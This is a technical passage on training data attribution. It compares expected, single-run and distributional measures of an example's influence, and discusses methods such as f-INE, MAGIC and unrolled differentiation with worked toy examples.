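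Panda and colleagues therefore define influence as how easily one can tell runs with the data from runs without it. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to delete an example, then trains a model, and an observer who sees only the measurement has to guess whether the example was there. The observer makes a type I error by declaring the example missing when it was present, and a type II error by declaring it present when it was missing. For each permitted type I error rate $\alpha$, the trade-off curve gives the lowest achievable type II error rate $\beta$. If the example has no effect, the curve is $\beta = 1 - \alpha$. The curve is lower when the two kinds of run are easier to tell apart.

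Once accuracy has some training noise, the curves for the two images cross, so neither image is more influential at every false-alarm rate. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, about what Jordan measured on CIFAR-10, and a 1% false-alarm rate, the observer detects the removal of the image with the rare large gain in about 11% of cases and the removal of the one with the steady gain in about 5%. At a 10% false-alarm rate, she detects the removal of the rare-gain image in 19% of cases and the steady-gain image in 27%.

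This definition also depends on how noisy training is. When training is almost noiseless, an example that changes the loss only slightly counts as highly influential, even if the change is too small to matter.

### The limit that restores one number

To get back to a ranking, Panda and colleagues use a result from differential privacy, the study of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. If the two distributions are bell curves with the same spread, whose means lie $\mu$ standard deviations apart, the trade-off curve depends only on $\mu$:

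$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The sign of $\mu$ gives the direction of the effect.

When the measurement itself follows these bell curves, $\mu$ is the signed signal-to-noise ratio $\Delta/\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is then the same for every example, ranking by $\mu$ orders examples the same way as ranking by expected effect. This case excludes removals with a rare, large effect, so the ambiguity disappears.

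Panda and colleagues argue that training leads to this case automatically because it consists of many small updates. Their limit theorem is similar to the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many small independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Their theorem requires that each update reveal very little about whether the example was present, that no single update dominate, and that the total evidence stay finite.

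Ordinary training doesn't seem to meet these conditions. In private training, engineers add random noise to every update, which hides whether a particular example was in the batch. Without that noise, a batch containing the example usually produces an update that no other batch could, so an observer who saw every update could usually be certain the example was there. The evidence is also concentrated in a few steps, because an example normally enters one batch per epoch. If a language model is trained for only one epoch, a single update contains all the direct evidence.

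Even if every update met the conditions, the theorem wouldn't determine the shape of the final trade-off curve. Panda and colleagues prove that the influence on the whole run is "at most" the combined influence of its steps. An observer who sees only the final measurement has less information than one who sees every update, so the curve for that observer could have a different shape. The bound also allows for an example whose removal matters in one run out of ten. Justifying a single number would require training a few hundred models with and without an example and checking that the curve has the predicted shape.

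### Can one run stand in for many?

The f-INE algorithm avoids those hundreds of runs by collecting readings during training. After each epoch, it draws two random batches, adds the example to one of them and computes how well each batch's gradients match the query's gradient. This match is the reading, and it approximates how much one update on the batch would change the query's loss. A hundred epochs give a hundred readings with the example and a hundred without it. To remove trends shared across training, the algorithm subtracts readings from an auxiliary model, so the "single run" involves training two models.

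The algorithm then tries many thresholds for separating the two sets of readings, converts the error rates at each into a value of $\mu$, and keeps the largest in magnitude. If the Gaussian assumption held exactly, every threshold would give the same $\mu$ apart from sampling error, so choosing the largest favours chance differences in the tails. If one of the hundred readings with the example lies above a threshold and four of the hundred without it do, that threshold alone gives an estimate of about 0.58.

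A larger problem is that readings from one run vary differently from measurements from separate runs. Readings from one run all share the same initial weights, and part of their spread comes from the difference between early and late training. Panda and colleagues recognise that the readings are not independent and use the subtraction to try to reduce the dependence, but it can't show what would have happened with other initial weights.

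K and Søgaard's results allow a rough check of whether variation within a run can substitute for variation between runs. They point out that TracIn can be seen as Grad-Dot averaged over the checkpoints of a single run. On MNIST, Grad-Dot gave a top-10% overlap of 58% on final models, 62% when averaged over checkpoints and 87% when averaged over 20 separate models. On CoMNIST, the figures were 65%, 61% and 78%. Variation within a run was a poor substitute in these experiments, although they tested averages and not the f-INE score itself.

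The largest test of f-INE used Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned it on instructions that included 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and, in a second case, 50 about abortion. They compared f-INE with LESS, which adapts TracIn to language models and averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. For Biden, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. This is good evidence that f-INE is useful for finding poisoned data.

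The stability result is harder to interpret. Panda and colleagues trained with three seeds and divided the standard deviation of each example's score by the absolute value of its mean. Averaged over all the data, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the ratio becomes very large when a mean is near zero. Adding a positive constant to positive scores would lower the ratio without changing their order. f-INE also keeps the largest value over all thresholds, which pushes scores away from zero and may account for some of the improvement. Measuring how much of the top 10% stays the same when the seed changes would show more directly whether f-INE gives a steadier list than LESS.

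## Is the question about one trained model or about the training procedure?

Suppose a deployed classifier mislabels a photograph, and its developer suspects one training image. She can ask what a new model would do, on average, if she trained it without that image. She can also ask what this very model would have done. The expected effect answers the question about new models. The single-run effect, with the deployed model's own seed $s_0$ in both runs, answers the question about the deployed one. Although the first is just the average of the second over seeds, the two can give very different answers, as these invented losses on the photograph show:

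| Seed | Loss with the image | Loss without it | Single-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

If these were the only possible seeds, removing the image would not change the average loss of a new model. But if the deployed model came from seed 2, the image raised its loss from 0.50 to 0.90, and a ranking by expected effect would not show this.

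### What the average leaves out

Datamodels and TRAK both aim to estimate the average effect of training examples across training runs. The regression behind a datamodel pools a huge number of runs with different seeds, so effects that change sign with the seed tend to cancel in the coefficients. Park and colleagues average TRAK scores over several models because the training data cannot, by definition, explain a difference between two models trained on the same data.

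Ilyas and Engstrom express this as a split in the prediction error. If $\hat f(D')$ is a method's prediction for a dataset $D'$, its average squared error over seeds is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\hat f(D') - f(D', s))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f(D') - \mathbb{E}_s f(D', s)\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\, f(D', s)}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

A method that predicts the average exactly reduces the reducible part to zero. The irreducible part is the training noise. In the table, the best prediction for the full dataset is 0.75, and its root-mean-square error for the loss of an individual model is still about 0.21.

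Ilyas and Engstrom call the irreducible part "fundamentally unattributable to data". That is right for a prediction made without knowing the seed, but it can mislead someone studying a particular model. With seed 2, the image raised the loss by 0.40. The seed determined whether the image raised or lowered the loss, and an average over seeds doesn't capture such an effect. Ilyas and Engstrom address this by holding the seed fixed, which makes the variance zero, so the measurement depends only on the data.

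### Differentiating through one run

With the seed fixed, training is one particular sequence of updates. The MAGIC method differentiates the measurement with respect to each example's weight through that sequence. It then predicts the effect of removing an example by assuming the measurement changes at that same rate as the example's weight goes from 1 to 0.

The calculation runs backwards from the end of training, starting with the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final parameters. For each update, it computes how much each example in the batch changed the measurement through that update, and then how sensitive the measurement is to the state before the update. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all updates.

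Here is a model with one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it sees. Example A has the value 4 and example B has the value 6, so the parameter goes to 2 and then to 4. If the measurement is the final parameter, B's score is 2, the size of its own update. A also moved the parameter by 2, but the next update halved that difference, so A's score is 1. Removing each example confirms these scores, since the final parameter is 3 without A and 2 without B. If B had come first, the scores would have been 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. A single-run effect therefore depends on an example's place in the sequence as well as its content.

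A real run has far too many intermediate states to store. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, the algorithm that MAGIC uses to avoid storing them all. REPLAY saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others as the backward calculation needs them, so the memory required grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

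The derivative also has to be informative, which requires training to be smooth in the data weights. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the measurement. Standard training often isn't smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that its derivatives were often infinite. They made training smoother for a small residual network by widening the layers, moving batch normalisation before the activation functions and scaling down the final outputs, which slightly reduced accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training for a few hundred updates first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then exclude whatever the model learned from the data in those updates. A developer who wants exact scores for a deployed model may therefore have to plan for them before training it.

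### Near-perfect scores in short runs

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 600 updates, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Google's open-weight Gemma-2B fine-tuned with LoRA on about 270,000 instructions. They removed random subsets of the data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the losses with MAGIC's predictions. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Earlier methods scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also got the absolute size of the changes in loss about right. Its accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a straight-line estimate gets worse further from the full dataset.

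The earlier methods were at a disadvantage in this comparison. TRAK is designed to predict an average over seeds, but here it was scored on one particular run. Even a perfect estimate of the expected effects would have scored lower wherever that run differed from the average, so part of the gap comes from the change of target.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every query, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can instead process a weighted mixture of queries. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) run passes on a limited number of mixtures and estimate each query's scores from the results. On CIFAR-10 and a language model with 92 million parameters, their estimates beat the alternatives they tested with the same amount of computation.

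### What happens in a longer run

The three tests of MAGIC used short training or fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 updates. The sensitivity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per update. Over the whole run, this compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$, but ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers can't exceed about $3 \times 10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite.

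An approximation that Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) use in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* helps to explain such growth. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_k$ and batch Hessian $H_k$ at step $k$, the effect of leaving $z$ out of step $t$ of a $T$-step run is roughly

$$\eta_t \, \nabla m_q(\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

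Each later update multiplies the disturbance by $I - \eta_k H_k$. Where the loss curves gently upwards, this factor is below one and the disturbance shrinks, as A's did in the toy example. Where the loss curves downwards, or upwards too sharply for the learning rate, the disturbance grows.

When Lee and colleagues capped the growing sensitivity, all the scores became finite, but the LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, far below 0.96. Each figure rests on 12 retraining subsets, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and capping means the scores are no longer exact derivatives.

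Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters and attributed only the next 100 updates. The median LDS ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across four such windows. In the smaller model, with 256 text blocks per update, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 updates, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also identifies the length of training, along with the learning rate, as a main source of error in related first-order methods. But attributing a 100-update window is a narrower question, because it takes the checkpoint as given and leaves out the data that produced it.

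Lee and colleagues also compared rankings of the same text blocks from runs with different seeds. The correlations were between 0.00 and 0.08, and the top 5% overlapped about as much as expected by chance. The invented table is therefore plausible, since scores can predict one run well and be almost useless for predicting another.

Ilyas and Engstrom point out that someone with perfect single-run predictions for many seeds could average them to get the expected effect, but the expected effect doesn't determine what happens in any one run. The averaging could take a lot of computation. If scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.08, then by the formula for averaged scores given earlier, two averages would each need about 100 runs to have a correlation of 0.9. With MAGIC, computing one such average for a single query would take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs.

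### What counts as the same run without the example?

Using the same seed after deleting an example doesn't guarantee the same random choices for the examples that remain. Deleting an image from the file list can move the others to different batches. If six images are in the batches AB, CD and EF, for example, deleting B can give AC, DE and F. If the training code also draws random crops one after another from a single stream of random numbers, the later images get different crops as well. In language-model training, documents often sit end to end in fixed-length blocks, so deleting one can shift the text in every later block.

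*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019) adopts a convention for what removing an example means. The comparison run starts from the same weights and uses the same batches, but it omits the removed example's gradient and still divides by the original batch size. Setting the example's weight to zero, as MAGIC does, normally has the same result. Chen and colleagues treat zero weight as equivalent to removal, which is true only under a convention like this one.

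The convention still leaves some choices open. After removing one image from a batch of 500, the developer can divide the summed loss by 500 or by 499, and dividing by 499 gives each remaining image about 0.2% more weight. Batch normalisation rescales each image's activations using the mean and spread of the whole batch, so an image with zero weight in the loss still affects the others unless the developer also excludes it from that calculation.

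We also have to decide how many of the example's appearances to remove. Wang and colleagues remove it from one update and leave all later batches unchanged. This removes the example completely in a one-epoch run, but leaves eleven appearances in a twelve-epoch run. Under their definition, two identical copies can receive different scores because they were used at different times in training. If the order is random, though, the copies have equal expected effects, since each is equally likely to occupy any position. When Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 410 million parameters, estimated influence varied a good deal with timing. It was high very early in training, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end.

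### When the run cannot be repeated

A developer may fix every random choice and still get a different model when training again. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, starting from 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. When several graphics processors combine their gradients, the order of the additions can vary from run to run. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of randomness in image generators, isolates this source of variation by training 24 times with the initial weights, the data order and the random noise in the loss all fixed.

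*The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes a framework that reproduces experiments bit for bit, but the exact results will probably differ on different hardware. In the long training runs that Jordan studied, changing the numerical precision at the first step produced nearly as much disagreement as changing the seed. If the hardware introduces such changes by itself, $f(D, s_0)$ has no single value, and neither does the single-run effect. The developer would then also have to hold the order of the arithmetic fixed.

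In a run that sensitive, the single-run effect is much less interesting, even if the developer can repeat the run exactly. Almost any tiny change may alter the prediction as much as removing the suspect image does. The model would have behaved differently without the image, but the image's content would have little to do with the difference. She can check whether removing a few unrelated images one at a time, or making tiny changes to the weights, moves the measurement just as much. The derivative doesn't help, because the slope at full weight is a poor guide to what happens at zero weight when the measurement swings back and forth in between.

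### Explaining a model or planning the next one

The single-run effect is the better target for explaining a deployed model's behaviour. If a rights holder asks whether her article contributed to a particular output, an average over models that nobody trained or released doesn't answer her question. But estimating the single-run effect requires a run that the developer can repeat, a stated convention for removal, and a check that the effect is larger than that of an arbitrary small disturbance. If the developer of a large model cannot repeat its training, the expected effect may be the only one they can estimate, and they should then describe it as a fact about the training procedure.

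The expected effect is usually the right target when deciding how to do the next training run, because that run will have a new seed and probably other changes. An image that hurt the deployed model may help the next one. But researchers also use single-run scores to plan ahead. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to guide the collection of new data for imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying demonstrations. Engstrom and colleagues used derivatives through training to choose data for DataComp, a competition in selecting images and captions. They beat the previous best result by about as much as that result had beaten random selection.

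This success doesn't show that one run's ranking would have been enough. Engstrom and colleagues recomputed the derivatives after each change to the dataset and altered only a random portion of the selection each time, which may have kept the quirks of any one run from dominating. They also aimed for a low average loss over many test items, where seed-specific effects have more chance to cancel than for one photograph.

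## What changes if the target is a distribution over trained models?

The expected effect and the single-run effect each reduce an example's influence on a query to one number. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think this leaves out too much. In their framework, distributional attribution, a dataset determines a probability distribution over models, and each training run draws one model from it. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without that example in the dataset.

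### Comparing two distributions

Let $X$ be the measurement from a model trained on the full dataset with a random seed, and $Y$ the measurement from a model trained without the example $z$. If $P_X$ and $P_Y$ are their distributions over seeds, the distributional influence of $z$ is

$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta(P_X \,\|\, P_Y),$$

where $\Delta$ is any function that expresses how two distributions differ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest three:

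| Version | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean influence | $\mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y)$ |
| Variance influence | $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$ |
| Wasserstein influence | $W_2(P_X, P_Y)$ |

Mean influence is the expected effect with the sign reversed. Variance influence is positive when removing the example makes the outcome less predictable. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. If both arms have the same number of runs, we can compute it by sorting each arm's measurements from lowest to highest, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the differences.

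Here are invented losses for an example that affects only the spread:

| Run | Loss with the example | Loss without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | +0.2 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The mean influence is zero, so a ranking by expected effect would put this example at the bottom. But removing it doubles the standard deviation of the loss, from 0.16 to 0.32. The variance influence is 0.075 and the Wasserstein influence is 0.16. If the developer cannot accept a loss above 1.3, removing the example raises the share of unacceptable runs from zero to one in four.

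For a measurement that is a single number, the squared Wasserstein distance splits into parts:

$$W_2^2 = \big(\mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y)\big)^2 + (\sigma_X - \sigma_Y)^2 + \text{a term for differences in shape}.$$

It therefore detects a change in the mean, spread or shape, but it can't be negative, so the developer can't tell from it whether the example helped or hurt.

Distributional influence also doesn't replace the single-run effect, because removing an example can change each model's loss substantially while barely changing the distribution of losses. In the earlier table of four seeds, removing the suspect image changed each model's loss by 0.3 or 0.4. Sorted, the losses are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 with the image and 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 without it, so the Wasserstein distance is only 0.07.

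### Examples that mainly affect the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show the difference in a small regression problem with a single input variable. They look at how predictions at one test input vary with the seed. The most important training point is $x_{30}$ by mean influence but $x_{31}$ by Wasserstein influence. Removing $x_{31}$ moves the average prediction only modestly but makes the predictions much more uncertain.

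An MNIST experiment with a small network used influence functions to look for training images whose removal would change the variance of a measurement but hardly change its mean. Retraining confirmed the predicted changes. These images differed from the ones that most affected the mean.

Both demonstrations use selected examples, so they don't show how often the choice of $\Delta$ matters. A comparison of rankings by Mlodozeniec and colleagues gives a better idea. They drew 20 random subsets of the training data, each leaving out 10% of the examples, and retrained 50 times on each. They ranked the subsets by the size of the change in the mean, by Wasserstein influence and by variance influence. The "footrule distance" in this table is the total number of places by which items move between two rankings. It can't exceed 200 here, and two random orderings would differ by about 133.

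| Comparison with the ranking by mean | UCI Concrete | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein: footrule distance | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Wasserstein: top-10% overlap | 47% | 54% |
| Variance: footrule distance | 129.7 | 106.3 |
| Variance: top-10% overlap | 8% | 11% |

(UCI Concrete is a standard dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients.)

The Wasserstein ranking mostly follows the mean ranking, while the variance ranking is nearly unrelated to it, especially on UCI Concrete. Changes in variance may carry separate information, but noise would produce the same result. A variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, and removing a random tenth of the data may well change the true variance by less than that. The measured changes in variance probably contained some signal, because unrolled differentiation, described below, could predict them in these experiments.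 Influence functions and their approximations predicted them poorly, despite the MNIST demonstration.

Estimating the Wasserstein distance from a limited number of retrained models also inflates it. If an example has no effect and a researcher trains 50 independent models in each arm, chance differences in the means and spreads alone produce a distance of about a quarter of the training noise $\sigma$. In the earlier photograph example, where the noise was 20 times the photograph's effect, that distance would be five times the effect.

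### Shifting models instead of retraining them

Estimating $P_Y$ by retraining would take as much computation as before, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues construct approximate samples from it. They train several models on the full dataset with different seeds. For each model, they compute the response, an estimate of how its parameters would change if the example's weight fell to zero. They add each response to its model's parameters to get a second set of models, then compare the measurements of the two sets.

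The procedure gives each model its own shift, so it can predict a change in spread, whereas a common shift for all the models would change only the mean. In the table of invented losses, the responses would supply the "Change" column, where the low losses fall and the high losses rise.

To test this, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 small networks on UCI Concrete and predicted the effect of removing a fixed, randomly chosen tenth of the data. The shifted models' outputs were closer than the original models' outputs to those of retrained models, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. This is a fairly easy test because the baseline was to predict no change.

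### Carrying the response through training

Unrolled differentiation is the most direct way to compute the response. It treats the whole training run as one long formula and differentiates the final parameters with respect to the example's weight. Suppose each update of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a batch of $B$ examples and a learning rate $\eta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B} \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla L_i(\theta_t).$$

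Differentiating both sides with respect to the fraction of $z$'s weight that is removed gives a matching rule for the response $r_t$:

$$r_{t+1} = \left(I - \frac{\eta_t}{B} \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla^2 L_i(\theta_t)\right) r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \delta_t \nabla L_z(\theta_t),$$

where $\delta_t$ is 1 if $z$ is in the batch and 0 otherwise. The response starts at zero because the initial weights don't depend on the data. Whenever $z$ appears, the last term adds the push that the model would have missed without it. At every update, the term in large brackets shrinks or stretches the accumulated response, as described earlier. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues scale the response up by the size of the dataset and divide by that size at the end.)

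For example, a model with a single parameter that starts at 0 can learn the mean of the five numbers from the first section, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.5 and all five numbers in every batch, the parameter goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 on its way to 4. The response to removing the 10 goes to −1.0, −1.3, −1.35 and −1.325, and eventually settles at −1.2. This matches the earlier influence-function estimate and is still 0.3 short of the true shift of −1.5.

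MAGIC computes the same kind of derivative backwards, for one query and all the training examples. The forward rule runs alongside training and gives the effect of one example or group on every query. It doesn't need to store earlier states of the model, but it needs an extra vector as large as the model for each example or group. Covering all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images individually would take 50,000 such vectors.

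*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between influence functions and unrolling. Influence functions take less computation, but they ignore multi-stage training and the optimiser's tendency to favour some solutions over others. Unrolling accounts for both but is hard to scale.

### When the response becomes an influence function

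In the five-number example, the response settled at the influence-function estimate because the loss has a single lowest point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for losses with many minima. If a training run approaches a local minimum $\theta^*$, its response approaches

$$\frac{1}{n} H^{+} \nabla L_z(\theta^*) + r_{\text{flat}}.$$

The first part is the influence function at that minimum. $H^+$ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the curvature in directions where the training loss curves and gives zero in flat directions, where it doesn't. The second part, $r_{\text{flat}}$, lies entirely in the flat directions. It depends on the history of the training run and may never converge.

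Different training runs can reach different minima, each with its own influence function. This is why Mlodozeniec and colleagues call influence functions "secretly distributional". Adding an example's influence function to each of many trained models gives approximate samples from the distribution of models trained without that example, even though the loss has no unique minimum.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

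- The curvature of the loss and the example's gradient are bounded and don't change abruptly as the parameters move.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, so that training can travel any distance, but their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise from batching dies out. A rate proportional to $1/t$ qualifies, while a constant rate doesn't.
- The parameters and the response stay bounded during training.
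- At a minimum, the removed example doesn't pull along a flat direction. Nothing would counteract such a pull, so the response would keep growing.
- Curvature at the minima can be exactly zero, but apart from that it can't be arbitrarily small.
- Training without batch noise, started near the minima, would settle into one of them quickly enough.

The theorem does not cover runs that end at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Along a downward-curving direction, every update multiplies the response by more than 1. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge there, because an arbitrarily small change in the data can send the run to one side or the other.

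The flat part matters only if the measurement changes along flat directions. In some networks, for example, one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing any output, so moving in that direction does not affect the measurement. For linear and logistic regression, and related models, the flat part is zero throughout training. On UCI Concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the gradient of the measurement had almost no flat component, but their queries came from the same dataset as the training examples. The measurement on a query unlike anything in the training data could well depend more on flat directions.

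They also checked the convergence on UCI Concrete, with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For 103 test points, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training. It was higher with smaller learning rates, as the theory predicts. However, both methods only give estimates, which could share the same errors.

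### A derivation from statistical physics

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't follow a training run at all. It assumes that the final parameters come from a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for systems that heat keeps knocking out of their lowest-energy state. With the average training loss $R$ in the role of energy, the probability density of the parameters is

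$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-\beta R(\theta)},$$

where a large $\beta$ corresponds to a low temperature. A version of SGD with deliberately added noise settles into this distribution, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it as a stand-in for ordinary training.

As the temperature falls, almost all the probability concentrates at the global minima. Removing an example changes the loss and therefore the distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider small, smooth, invertible shifts that move the old distribution towards the new one. They judge these shifts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, divided by $\beta$ in the low-temperature limit. They prove that, for a small enough change in the example's weight, the best shifts are the ones that equal the influence function at the minima.

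For the five numbers, the old distribution is a bell curve centered at 4 with variance $1/\beta$. Removing the 10 gives a bell curve centered at 2.5 with variance $1.25/\beta$. The mismatch per unit of $\beta$ is 0.9 if the models stay where they are, and shifting them all by −1.2 reduces it to 0.036.

But a constant shift leaves the spread unchanged, while the true standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.12. Evaluating the influence formula separately at each model's parameters would overestimate this growth, multiplying the spread by 1.2. Both shifts are equally good under the theorem because the spread around a minimum vanishes in the limit. The theorem therefore supports using influence functions to predict where the distribution moves, but not how wide it becomes. This may be part of the reason they predicted changes in variance so poorly.

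### Does real training meet the conditions?

The theorem about SGD describes an endless run, so the practical question is how soon the response gets close to its limit. Take a direction with constant curvature $\lambda$, a constant learning rate $\eta$ and an average push $g$ from the removed example. After $t$ updates, the response in that direction is

$$\frac{g}{\lambda}\left[1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\right].$$

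The influence function assumes that the bracket has reached 1. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained on UCI Concrete for 580 updates with a learning rate of 0.03. If we ignore the momentum they used, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 would have covered less than 2% of the distance by then, and covering 90% would take about 77,000 updates. The influence function would overstate the response in this direction by a factor of almost 60. Because it divides by the curvature $\lambda$, it gives the most weight to the directions that take longest to settle. Damping limits this error by keeping the divisor from getting too small.

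More training can widen the gap at first. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies cases in which the error of an unrolled derivative grows before it shrinks, even though the parameters steadily approach the solution. In the five-number example, the gap to −1.2 also grows slightly, from 0.1 after two updates to 0.15 after three.

Large language models are a harder case because developers usually stop training them well before convergence, and an example may appear only once. The influence function contains only the example's gradient at the end of training, so it can't depend on when the example appeared. Wang and colleagues' estimates did depend on timing, which suggests that the response in their run was far from its limit.

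The condition on learning rates is probably less of a problem. No finite schedule can satisfy or violate it, and many developers reduce the rate towards the end. However, the theorem covers plain SGD, while the experiments on UCI Concrete used momentum and clipped large gradients, and the paper mentions no learning-rate decay. The correlation of 0.9 is encouraging because it appeared outside the proof's exact conditions, but the proof doesn't fully explain it.

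Assuming a bounded response is more troublesome because it rules out the runaway growth that Lee and colleagues found in a long run, which is one of the main ways unrolling fails. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also note that without a penalty on large weights, a converged network's Hessian generally still has negative curvature. Such a network isn't at a local minimum, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

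Even at a minimum of the loss, someone has to decide which directions count as flat. By default, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat curvature below one ten-thousandth of the largest value as zero. Before damping, the influence function therefore gives a very large weight to a direction just above this threshold and none to one just below it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids inverting the Hessian by averaging over many plausible parameter settings near the trained model.

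### Runs that end in a different place

Removing an example can also send training to a different basin, a separate low region of the loss surface. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as a reason not to fix the seed. A small shift around the old solution can't predict a model that ends up in another basin, but it can still predict the distribution of trained models if as many runs enter each basin as leave it.

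If they don't balance out, the method can miss the whole effect. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which trains a model to click and type on a screen, reports outcomes split in this way. In its hardest setting, the trained behaviour appeared at a rate near 0.09 in 40% of runs and near 0.80 in the other 60%. The evidence for two separate clusters is weak (ten runs, p = 0.07), and some of the spread came from fresh draws of training data. But suppose the clusters are real, and removing one example changes the split to 50% each without moving either cluster. The mean then falls from 0.52 to 0.45, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.22, but an influence function evaluated within each cluster would predict no change.

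Exact unrolling does in principle capture the change in the proportion of runs that end in each basin, at least if training is smooth. A few seeds lie close to the boundary between basins, and those runs have enormous responses. Averaged over all possible seeds, these responses would account for the change in proportions. A researcher with 10 or 50 models will probably miss these seeds. Even if one turns up, shifting that model in a straight line by its response will land it in the other basin only by luck.

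The derivation from Boltzmann distributions rules out such changes by assuming that every global minimum has the same loss on the removed example. If some minima fit the example worse than others, removing it would make those minima more probable. The assumption is reasonable for a network that fits all its training data perfectly, but much less so for a language model that has seen each document once.

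Data pruning provides the strongest practical evidence for the distributional reading. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 10 seeds and used influence functions to select 5,000 images whose removal should lower the validation loss. In one version, they selected a separate set for each model and retrained with that model's seed. In the other, they averaged the scores over the 10 models and removed the same set from all of them. Both versions improved on training with all the data, and the shared set increased accuracy more on average. If influence functions predicted individual runs perfectly, the separate sets should have done at least as well.

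This is good evidence against reading the scores as exact predictions about one run. But averaging over 10 models also removes much of the estimator's random error, and that alone could explain the advantage. The experiment used mean influence, so it did not test whether the spread or shape of a distribution makes a better target than the expected effect.

### Choosing what counts as a difference

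The framework leaves the choice of $\Delta$ to the user, and that choice can determine which example ranks first. In Panda and colleagues' example, one image adds 0.1 points in every run and the other adds 1 point in one run out of ten, so their mean influence is equal. Ignoring training noise, the Wasserstein influence is 0.1 for the first image and 0.32 for the second, because $W_2$ squares the differences, which gives extra weight to rare, large ones. The $W_1$ version of the distance averages absolute differences instead and gives 0.1 for both. The f-INE score is another option for $\Delta$.

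Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance for benchmarks because it captures more than the mean. For someone who uses the scores, the better choice depends on the decision. A developer who wants consistent results across training runs needs variance influence. A developer worried about rare failures might do better with the change in the probability that the loss exceeds some limit, which also fits the definition. On a diffusion model trained to generate art, the Wasserstein, mean and single-seed rankings selected different training images. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used only five models there and didn't retrain without those images, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is real.

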